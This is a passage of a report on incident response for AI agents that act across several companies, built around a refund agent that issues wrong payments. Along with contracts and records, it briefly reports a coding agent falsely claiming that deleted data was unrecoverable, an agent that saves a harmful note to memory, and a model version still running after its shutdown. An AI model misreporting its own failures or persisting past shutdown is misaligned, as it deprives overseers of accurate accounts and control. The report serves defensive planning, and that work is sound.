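Responders should then save evidence in the order it would disappear, starting with the live session and the process's memory, then local files, providers' logs and the records of the tools the agent used. The draft is based on published incidents and ordinary investigative practice, and nobody had tested it in a real incident when it appeared in June 2026. The order still makes sense because the first step both stops the payments and preserves the evidence.

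A responder can freeze a process only if they can reach it. The retailer can't freeze software on the platform's servers, so it has to ask the platform to take a copy before ending the session. If the platform keeps full records of every step, killing the process loses little. If it keeps only the final messages, the retailer needs to know this before an incident.

AI Investigations also suggests watching an agent for 60 seconds before stopping it, if this is safe, because its behaviour is evidence. Watching the refund agent for a minute would allow 20 more wrong payments, which is too many unless the payment provider is already holding them.

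Responders should not rely on the agent's own account of the failure. In a 2025 incident, a coding agent from the company Replit falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data it had deleted. A retailer that believed a similar claim might not call the payment provider to cancel pending refunds.

### Memory that survives a restart

Ending a session clears the agent's working memory, but many agents save notes for later. Suppose the refund agent has recorded that several small payments are the quickest way to settle a claim. After a restart, it reads the note and begins splitting refunds again.

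Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort attacks on agents partly by where they persist. Some last only for a session, while others survive in credentials, long-term memory, searchable document collections or other agents. An accidental error can persist in the same places. This is a good reason for the Japan AI Safety Institute's idea of controlling memory writes separately, because the platform could then stop the agent from saving anything new as soon as someone suspects a fault.

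Deleting the note may not be enough. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes between blocking a harmful action, repairing the stored item that led to it and repairing everything agents derived from that item. The refund agent may have summarised its note in a message to the supplier's agent, which then saved its own version. To claim a full recovery, the companies would have to find such copies, test whether they still influence the agents and disclose what they could not inspect. They should also keep a sealed copy of the original note, since it may be the only explanation of what went wrong.

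Restoring an earlier version of the agent's state avoids some of this work but can cause new errors. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examined five systems that save and restore an agent's state. Recovery often failed in 1,735 test runs, partly because of outside services and because some effects of the agent's actions remained after the restore. If the platform restores the refund agent to its 9 a.m. state, the agent has no record of the refunds it paid at 10 a.m. and may pay them again. The checks that US agencies recommend before a restart should therefore include comparing the agent's records with the payment provider's.

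### Grounds for declaring an incident contained

Even in its own systems, OpenAI found another version of the model running in July after it thought it had shut every version down. The retailer has to judge whether everything has been shut down in systems it cannot enter.

Zhu and Wang propose three verdicts on containment instead of two. The first means that a withdrawn permission can no longer cause new actions, and that the companies have accounted for every action they accepted before their blocks took effect. The second means that someone has found a path still open. The third, "indeterminate", means that the evidence is missing or contradictory. Silence, a timeout or an agent's assurance that it has stopped never justifies changing an indeterminate verdict to a positive one. A company that offers no reliable way to query its system, block the permission, let it expire or confirm the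 outcome cannot contribute to a finding of containment.

Liu and colleagues similarly require evidence from every gateway and from the effects themselves, over a fixed period. In the eight cases they checked, accepting a stored notice as proof would have led to seven false declarations of success, and even accepting confirmation from the gateways would have led to five.

For the refund agent, the following would justify declaring the incident contained:

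- The companies have listed every route by which the agent's work could continue, including queues, sub-agents and the supplier's agent.
- Each company has confirmed when its own system began refusing the agent's requests, and a harmless test request has failed.
- The payment provider and the supplier have accounted for each request they accepted earlier, as completed, cancelled or still pending under a hold.
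- Nobody has found a new wrong payment or booking for longer than the slowest queue normally takes.

The retailer can't verify all of this at the supplier, but it can look for evidence outside the supplier's systems. If the token lasts 60 minutes and the supplier confirms that its software has not renewed it, access through that token ends when it expires. Customers would also notice if vans arrived to collect kettles they wanted to keep. This evidence is weaker than an inspection, because a customer may be away and the supplier may be wrong about its own software, but it is better than a message saying that the supplier is looking into the matter.

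If the supplier does not answer, the retailer can contain only its own side. It can refuse further messages from the supplier's agent and stop sending it returns. It should then report separately that payments are contained and that collections are indeterminate. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running agents, includes a similar report after a revocation. That report lists the agents that could not be reached, the delay, the actions completed beforehand and the remaining exposure. If the revocation takes longer than a preset limit, a person takes over.

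The full standard is hard to meet because Zhu and Wang's guarantee holds only if the list of routes is complete, and the retailer cannot know what a customer's AI browser has passed on to other agents. Waiting for certainty could stop the shop's refunds for weeks. Instead, the retailer could let clerks release refunds by hand while the supplier's status remains indeterminate, and keep the agent away from collections until the supplier has accounted for the last van.

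## Contracts and records between the companies involved

The supplier's agreement with the retailer before the incident determines whether it has to account for its vans. Their contract probably covers prices, delivery times and faulty goods, but it may not mention the supplier's booking agent, which could have come into use long after both sides signed.

### Gaps between two-party contracts

The retailer has separate contracts with its agent platform, cloud host, payment provider, identity service and supplier. The cloud host has its own contract with the model developer. The supplier has a similar set of contracts, perhaps involving a different model developer. If that developer's model starts booking collections that nobody ordered, the retailer can complain to the supplier, but it has no right to ask the developer for records or help. Its request has to pass through the supplier, then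 the supplier's agent platform and cloud host, and each may need a day to answer. A company whose website the agent breaks into probably has no contract with any of these companies.

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) warns that "isolated contracts create operational blind spots" and that handoffs fail when nobody oversees the whole system. Drafting each contract better would only partly help. The retailer can require the payment provider to hold refunds on request and the supplier to stop vans, but neither contract determines which should happen first or lets the payment provider tell the supplier what it has found.

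Developers also limit their responsibility by contract for whatever customers connect to a model. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic is not responsible for other companies' features that a customer uses through its service. OpenAI's *Service Terms* make anyone who builds a customised version of ChatGPT "solely responsible" for its content and for the outside actions it can take. Such terms are fair to a developer that did not choose the tools. But if the tool provider disclaims responsibility for the model in the same way, the retailer alone is responsible for the connection between model and tool, even if it built neither.

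A company can still stop another company's agent when the two have no contract. Anthropic may suspend a customer if one of Anthropic's vendors withdraws something the customer's access depends on. A vendor could therefore stop the refund agent of a retailer it has never dealt with, and would not owe the retailer an explanation.

### The published terms of Anthropic and OpenAI

Both developers publish standard terms for business customers. Anthropic's are dated 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. The comparison below uses those terms, the May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, and OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. A newer Services Agreement took effect the same day, according to ConductAtlas, so some details may have changed. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms* (2026)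 shows that the agreement still excluded indirect losses in August.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | The customer must promptly report a compromised account or an attack; a separate addendum covers personal data | The customer must promptly report unauthorised access; OpenAI reports a personal data breach "without undue delay" |
| Suspension of a customer | For a risk to the service, a breach of the rules, a legal bar, a material rise in costs or a vendor's withdrawal | When the law requires it, when the customer breaks the rules, or to prevent or end a "Security Emergency" |
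| Retention of records | No fixed period; each side destroys the other's confidential information on request, with exceptions | The customer configures retention periods; OpenAI deletes content within 30 days of the contract ending, with exceptions |
| Help during an incident | No general duty to help the customer investigate | "Reasonable assistance" with legal duties after a personal data breach |
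| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | The amount paid in the 12 months before the event, with exceptions such as gross negligence |

The notice duties mainly cover intrusions and data leaks. OpenAI defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or exposure of personal data. OpenAI's *Security Measures* similarly describe a response plan for events that compromise its services or customers' data. When the refund agent splits refunds, the service works and no data leaks, so these clauses don't require anyone to give notice. OpenAI could not realistically promise to report a breach of a refund limit it doesn't know about. By contrast, the developer may be the first to discover a fault in a model update. The closest clause in the OpenAI agreement provides for an email when an update materially reduces what the service can do, but it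 seems to be meant for planned changes.

Suspension rights mostly protect the developer's own service. If the supplier asks Anthropic at midnight to cut off the refund agent, Anthropic may have no clear ground in the contract for doing so unless the agent is endangering the service or the retailer has broken a rule or law. The clause that frees Anthropic from liability for a suspension covers only the listed grounds, so a careful employee would want to reach the retailer first. The retailer could avoid this delay by telling its providers in advance who else may request a pause, and for how long. OpenAI undertakes to try to keep any suspension narrow and to help restore access promptly, which is useful to a retailer that runs its fraud checks on the same account.

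A customer that reacts angrily to an incident can lose evidence under the providers' deletion rules. If the retailer ends its contract with OpenAI the day after an incident, the 30-day period for deleting its content begins, perhaps before investigators have asked for it. If the retailer uses Anthropic and demands that Anthropic destroy its data, it could lose evidence even sooner. The retailer should export the relevant records before taking either step. OpenAI's customers can also choose longer retention in their settings, but they have to do so before the incident.

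A retailer that pays a developer £300 a month could recover at most £3,600 under either cap. In the earlier example, the agent paid out £21,600 in half an hour. The caps make commercial sense, since no developer could underwrite every refund for £300 a month, but they leave the developer little financial reason to answer quickly.

The supplier has not agreed to any cap and might sue the developer directly. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the retailer had to cover OpenAI's costs if an outsider made a claim related to the retailer's application, and the cap did not apply to this duty. Anthropic's equivalent is also uncapped but covers only claims about the customer's data or about use that breaks Anthropic's rules. The retailer could therefore owe the developer far more than the developer would owe the retailer.

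A retailer that reaches the model through a cloud host has to check the host's terms too. CoSAI noted in May 2026 that Amazon Web Services had not published a shared responsibility model for AI, while Microsoft had one for Azure. For hosted model services such as Amazon's Bedrock, CoSAI makes the customer responsible for the application's design and safety systems, and the host responsible for the servers, gateways and basic safeguards. The retailer could ask the host to put this division into the contract, along with a time limit for answering urgent requests.

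### How notice periods add up

Suppose the order-tracking tool is part of the agent platform's product. At nine on Monday morning, the tool company discovers that its latest update has been marking undamaged kettles as broken. The refund agent has been issuing refunds for them, and the supplier's agent has been sending vans. The tool company has 72 hours to tell the platform. The platform then has 48 hours to tell the retailer, and the retailer has 24 hours to tell the supplier.

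If each company uses its full allowance, the platform hears on Thursday, the retailer on Saturday and the supplier on Sunday, each at 9 a.m. The supplier has waited 72 + 48 + 24 = 144 hours, or six days, even though every company met its deadline. If the retailer had negotiated the platform's deadline down to four hours, the supplier would still have waited 100 hours. If the tool company had to tell everyone on a shared contact list within 24 hours, the supplier would have heard on Tuesday.

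Most companies would probably phone sooner than their contracts require. But a lawyer who wants to check the facts can reasonably use the time the contract allows, and the delay grows with every company in the chain. The notice periods may also start at different times, with one company counting from its first suspicion and another from the end of its investigation. OpenAI's "without undue delay" period starts when it becomes aware of a breach and has no fixed length.

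### Records for a joint investigation

Even after everyone knows about the incident, no single company can explain it. Suppose the companies want to find out why the agent made one £80 payment:

| Record | What it could show | Who normally holds it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and messages | What the agent had been told about the claim | Agent platform; cloud host or developer for calls to the model | The retention period has ended |
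| Tool calls | The sum the agent requested, and when | Platform for the request; payment provider for its receipt | The two companies use different reference numbers |
| Model version | Whether the behaviour began with an update | Cloud host or developer | The platform saved only the model's general name |
| Delegated permissions | Who allowed the agent to pay, and up to what sum | Identity service; the supplier for its own agent | The system shows today's limit and not last week's |
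| Memory | Whether an old note influenced the decision | Platform | The agent has overwritten the note |
| Human decisions | Whether a clerk approved the payment | Retailer | The clerk approved it by telephone |

CoSAI's similar list of what agents should record includes the agent's identity and session, each tool call with its details, the model's reasoning if available, messages between agents, human overrides and attempts to cross a boundary. It leaves out the model version and the agent's saved memory, which the forty retailers in the earlier example would need to work out whether an update or an old note in memory caused the failure.

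Permissions are easy to overlook as records because people tend to think of them as settings. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000. While the agent is negotiating, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The buyer's records show a limit of $10,000, but the seller dealt with an agent that started with a $20,000 limit. Settling the matter fairly requires knowing when the limit changed and what the seller could have known about it. Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents issue a structured statement of the terms before committing to a deal, which would also give both companies the same record.

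Investigators also need to be able to match the companies' records. If the platform calls the payment "step 14" and the payment provider gives it a nine-digit number, they have to match the two by time and amount, which would be slow if there were a hundred payments of £80 within five minutes. A reference number that stays attached to the request from the first prompt to the final payment would easily solve this, but only if every company has agreed to store it. Even OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines of the July incident differ by hours in one place.

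### CoSAI's evidence requirements

CoSAI wants organisations to keep more evidence as their agents become more autonomous:

| Autonomy | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|
| Levels 0–1: a person starts every action | A list of the tools the agent may use, and ordinary application logs |
| Levels 2–3: a person approves or supervises | Evidence that approvals and limits work, records of reasoning and of attempts to cross a limit, and quarterly tests of the human override |
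| Levels 4–5: a person handles exceptions or reviews afterwards | Permission lists with regular reviews, full action logs including messages between agents, tests of every escalation step, and shutdown tests each month or after each deployment |

The refund agent is at level 4, so the retailer would have to test its shutdown every month. Judging by ISACA's poll, this would be a big change for many organisations. It is one of the quicker requirements to meet, since the test might take ten minutes on a quiet morning.

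The minimum evidence that CoSAI asks vendors to supply is less useful in an emergency. It asks model developers for a model card (a summary of the model's tests and intended uses), training data documentation, bias evaluations, red-teaming results and a list of software components. Cloud hosts should supply an independent security audit, a summary of their penetration tests and their service levels for incidents. Agent platforms should also supply an audit, along with documents on how their agents behave and how people can override them.

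These documents help a buyer choose a vendor, but only the service levels and the override instructions would be much use during an incident. None of them records what a particular agent did, so a retailer could collect them all and still discover that its platform deletes tool calls after a week. CoSAI also leaves penalties and remedies to contracts, regulation and company policy, so a vendor that fails to produce its evidence faces consequences only if the buyer has negotiated them.

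### Privacy defaults and missing evidence

Logs can be missing because a system is designed to protect privacy. Microsoft says AI systems often have strong privacy defaults, with "minimal logging, restricted retention, anonymized inputs". These settings make it harder to establish what a user saw, what data the model used or how an attacker manipulated it. For example, if the platform removes names and order numbers from customers' messages, investigators may have the text that misled the refund agent but be unable to connect it to a payment.

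Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* advises organisations to settle this conflict before an incident, and accepts that they will have to compromise on both privacy and investigation. The retailer might keep records of tool calls, model versions and permission changes for a year, since they contain little personal information. It could keep customers' messages for 30 days and replace names with codes that only two employees can reverse. If anyone reported an incident, all the companies would stop deleting the relevant records until the investigation ended.

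This last step needs an agreement, because the retailer can pause deletion only on systems it controls. CoSAI adds that an agent's intermediate reasoning and tool history may count as records under data protection rules. The retailer should therefore decide how long to keep them, and the platform should let it set that period. Keeping everything forever would give a thief many more customer complaints and addresses to steal, although it would be simpler.

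### Controls for agents that belong to different organisations

Many of these problems concern the boundary between the retailer and the supplier, where neither company governs the other's agent. Reid and colleagues propose several controls for such federated deployments. Each requires the companies to agree on something before an incident:

| Control | In the refund case | What the companies have to agree |
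|---|---|---|
| Joint response plan | The retailer stops refunds and the supplier stops collections at the same time | Who acts first, and whom to call at night |
| Shared incident reporting | The supplier hears about false returns before its drivers notice | What to report, and who may see the report |
| Joint testing | Both agents process invented returns in a shared test environment | Which versions take part, who pays and who sees the results |
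| Shared vocabulary | "Authorised" means that a clerk has approved the return | The exact meaning of such terms |
| Dispute clauses | An arbitrator decides who pays for a wasted van trip | The arbitrator, the acceptable evidence and the time allowed for cancelling |
| Shared identity system | The supplier can check that a request comes from the retailer's agent | Who issues identities, and how others verify them |
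| Signed logs | Neither company can secretly change its record of a booking | The format of the records, and who may read them |

When the retailer tests its agent alone, it has to imitate the supplier's agent and guess how the real one works. Joint testing uses both companies' agents, which Reid and colleagues consider more reliable. Simulations may still be good enough for a small retailer, especially if the supplier sends a few hundred examples of real messages.

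A company's digital signature on a log shows that the company stands by the record, but not that the record is accurate. If the supplier's software logs a collection as cancelled while the van is still on the road, the signature will still be valid. The retailer would at least know that the supplier had not rewritten the entry later.

Incompatible technical standards could delay several of these controls. If the retailer's platform and the supplier's platform use incompatible identity systems, somebody has to build and maintain a connection between them. Reid and colleagues report that no institution is clearly responsible for this work. The two companies could start with a shared vocabulary and a list of telephone numbers, neither of which depends on new technology.

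### Supplier agreements under the EU AI Act

Article 25 of the EU AI Act will soon require the provider (in the Act's narrow sense) of a high-risk AI system and the companies that supply its tools, services, components or processes to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that publish their components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

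Like the reporting duty in Article 73, the requirement applies from December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Suppose a company sells an agent that ranks job applicants and runs on another developer's model. The company has to report incidents and correct faults, so it would have good reason to ask the developer for version records and urgent technical help, and to get both into the contract before it sells the agent.

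Article 25 does not replace a joint response plan. It adds more two-party agreements, which cover what the provider needs to comply with the law, and that may not include an emergency contact who is available at weekends. An organisation that only uses the recruitment agent does not get the same right against the developer, although it can become a provider by putting its own name on the system or substantially modifying it. The refund agent probably falls outside both this rule and the reporting rules.

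### Standard clauses passed down the chain

Companies could write incident duties into their ordinary contracts and require their suppliers to accept the same duties. OpenAI already does this in other areas. Under its data processing addendum, companies that process customers' personal data on its behalf must accept obligations comparable to OpenAI's own, and OpenAI remains liable for their conduct within the usual limits. OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures* also require one group of subcontractors to follow additional policies that customers have imposed on OpenAI, so a large customer's rules can bind a company it has never negotiated with.

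For agents, a useful clause would require each company to:

- report harmful actions by an agent, even if no data has leaked and no attacker was involved
- send the first warning directly to everyone on a contact list, and not just to its own customer
- stop deleting specified records as soon as anyone on the list reports an incident
- answer a verified request for a pause within 30 minutes, with reasons if it refuses
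- obtain the same commitments from its own suppliers.

Once a few large platforms had adopted such a clause, most of their customers would get it without asking. It would also fix the six-day delay in the kettle example. But the duties pass only between buyers and sellers. The payment provider and the supplier both work with the retailer but sell nothing to each other, so they would owe each other no duty under the clause unless somebody drafted it specially. The chain of duties also ends at the first company that refuses to sign, which will often be the largest. And the telephone number in a clause could be wrong for years before anyone noticed.

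### A joint agreement with named contacts and rehearsals

The companies could instead sign one short agreement together. theCUBE Research's *Beyond Shared Responsibility*, an analysts' commentary, recommends that every handoff between companies have a named owner before an agent goes into use. The analysts argue that the companies otherwise end up negotiating these roles during the incident. They base this on conversations with security executives, not on a study of incident responses, but the July timeline at OpenAI and Hugging Face gives it some support.

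The analysts also usefully separate who performs a task, who answers for the result and who pays. The retailer and the supplier could agree in an afternoon that the supplier's night manager may cancel all collections when the retailer calls, even if they argue for months about the cost of wasted van trips.

Rehearsals would show whether the agreement works. CoSAI's 90-day rollout ends with simulated incidents. Microsoft recommends at least one exercise a year with an AI scenario and wants organisations to be able to take at least one containment step within an hour of declaring an incident. SANS asks whether a company has practised handling two or more serious incidents in the same week. That test is realistic for companies that share a model, because the platform's staff may be helping forty retailers at once.

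An exercise for the refund agent could take two hours on a Sunday evening. The retailer announces an invented fault and calls the payment provider, the platform and the supplier, while someone notes how long it takes to reach a person at each company who can act. The retailer then asks all three for their records of one harmless test refund and checks whether the times and reference numbers match. The retailer might find that the supplier can stop new bookings but not cancel existing ones, or that another AI agent answers the payment provider's emergency line.

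### Cost, confidentiality, liability and bargaining power

Rehearsals take a lot of staff time at companies with many customers. A payment provider that spent two hours a year on an exercise with each of its 50,000 merchants would need 100,000 hours. It could instead run a few exercises with representative merchants and give the rest a test line to call at any time. The companies can also limit the joint agreement to those that carry out the agent's actions. The eight companies around the refund agent would need 28 agreements if each pair made its own, but the retailer, the platform, the payment provider and the supplier could share one.

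Confidentiality clauses are a more immediate obstacle. Under Anthropic's terms, a customer's prompts and the model's answers are the customer's confidential information. Anthropic may share them only with its own employees, agents and advisers who need them, unless the law requires wider disclosure. If the supplier asked for the prompts behind 300 false collections, Anthropic would normally have to refuse. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement was similar but made an exception for information about abusive content once OpenAI had suspended a customer or ended the contract.

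The retailer could keep these protections and sign a narrow consent in advance, allowing its providers to give named companies specified records during an incident. Times, order numbers and amounts would often be enough at first. With these, the supplier can identify which bookings to cancel without reading any complaints.

To ease the fear that an early warning will be used as evidence, the agreement could state that a warning is not an admission of fault and that the parties will not use it against one another. This would not bind an affected party that had not signed. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, suggests a reporting channel that removes identities, like the one in aviation, so that engineers can describe failures without fear of repercussions. Such a channel would help more with learning from the incident later than with stopping it.

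A rehearsal report could also damage a company in court after a real incident if it showed that nobody answered the emergency line and the company then did nothing. It would still be better to hold the rehearsal and set a date for each repair, even though a cautious lawyer might advise against it, because a company that has never tested its emergency line may look just as careless.

Small buyers have the least room to negotiate. Anthropic can change its standard terms with 30 days' notice, but a customer can change them only if Anthropic signs. The agent platform has more influence because it buys for thousands of retailers, and it could offer them all the same incident terms. A trade association could publish a standard agreement for its members to use with suppliers. Under Article 25, the EU's AI Office may recommend voluntary model contract terms, which small companies outside the high-risk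 rules could also copy.

The retailer can do some of this without anyone's consent. It can copy the platform's logs to its own storage every night, record the model version with each refund and keep a dated history of permission changes. Like Hugging Face, SANS advises arranging access to an AI model for investigations before an incident happens. It also points small teams to a free framework, still a proof of concept, that connects AI agents to more than 200 incident response tools.

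For most small retailers, the sensible choice is probably a platform with good standard clauses, plus a one-page agreement with the payment provider and the supplier, or with the supplier alone if the payment provider won't sign. The page would need only the night-time contacts, the steps each company will take on request, the records it will keep and the date of the next exercise. It should also commit the companies to passing on warnings from outsiders, because someone whose website the agent has entered will not know which company to call and may well start with the one named on the van.
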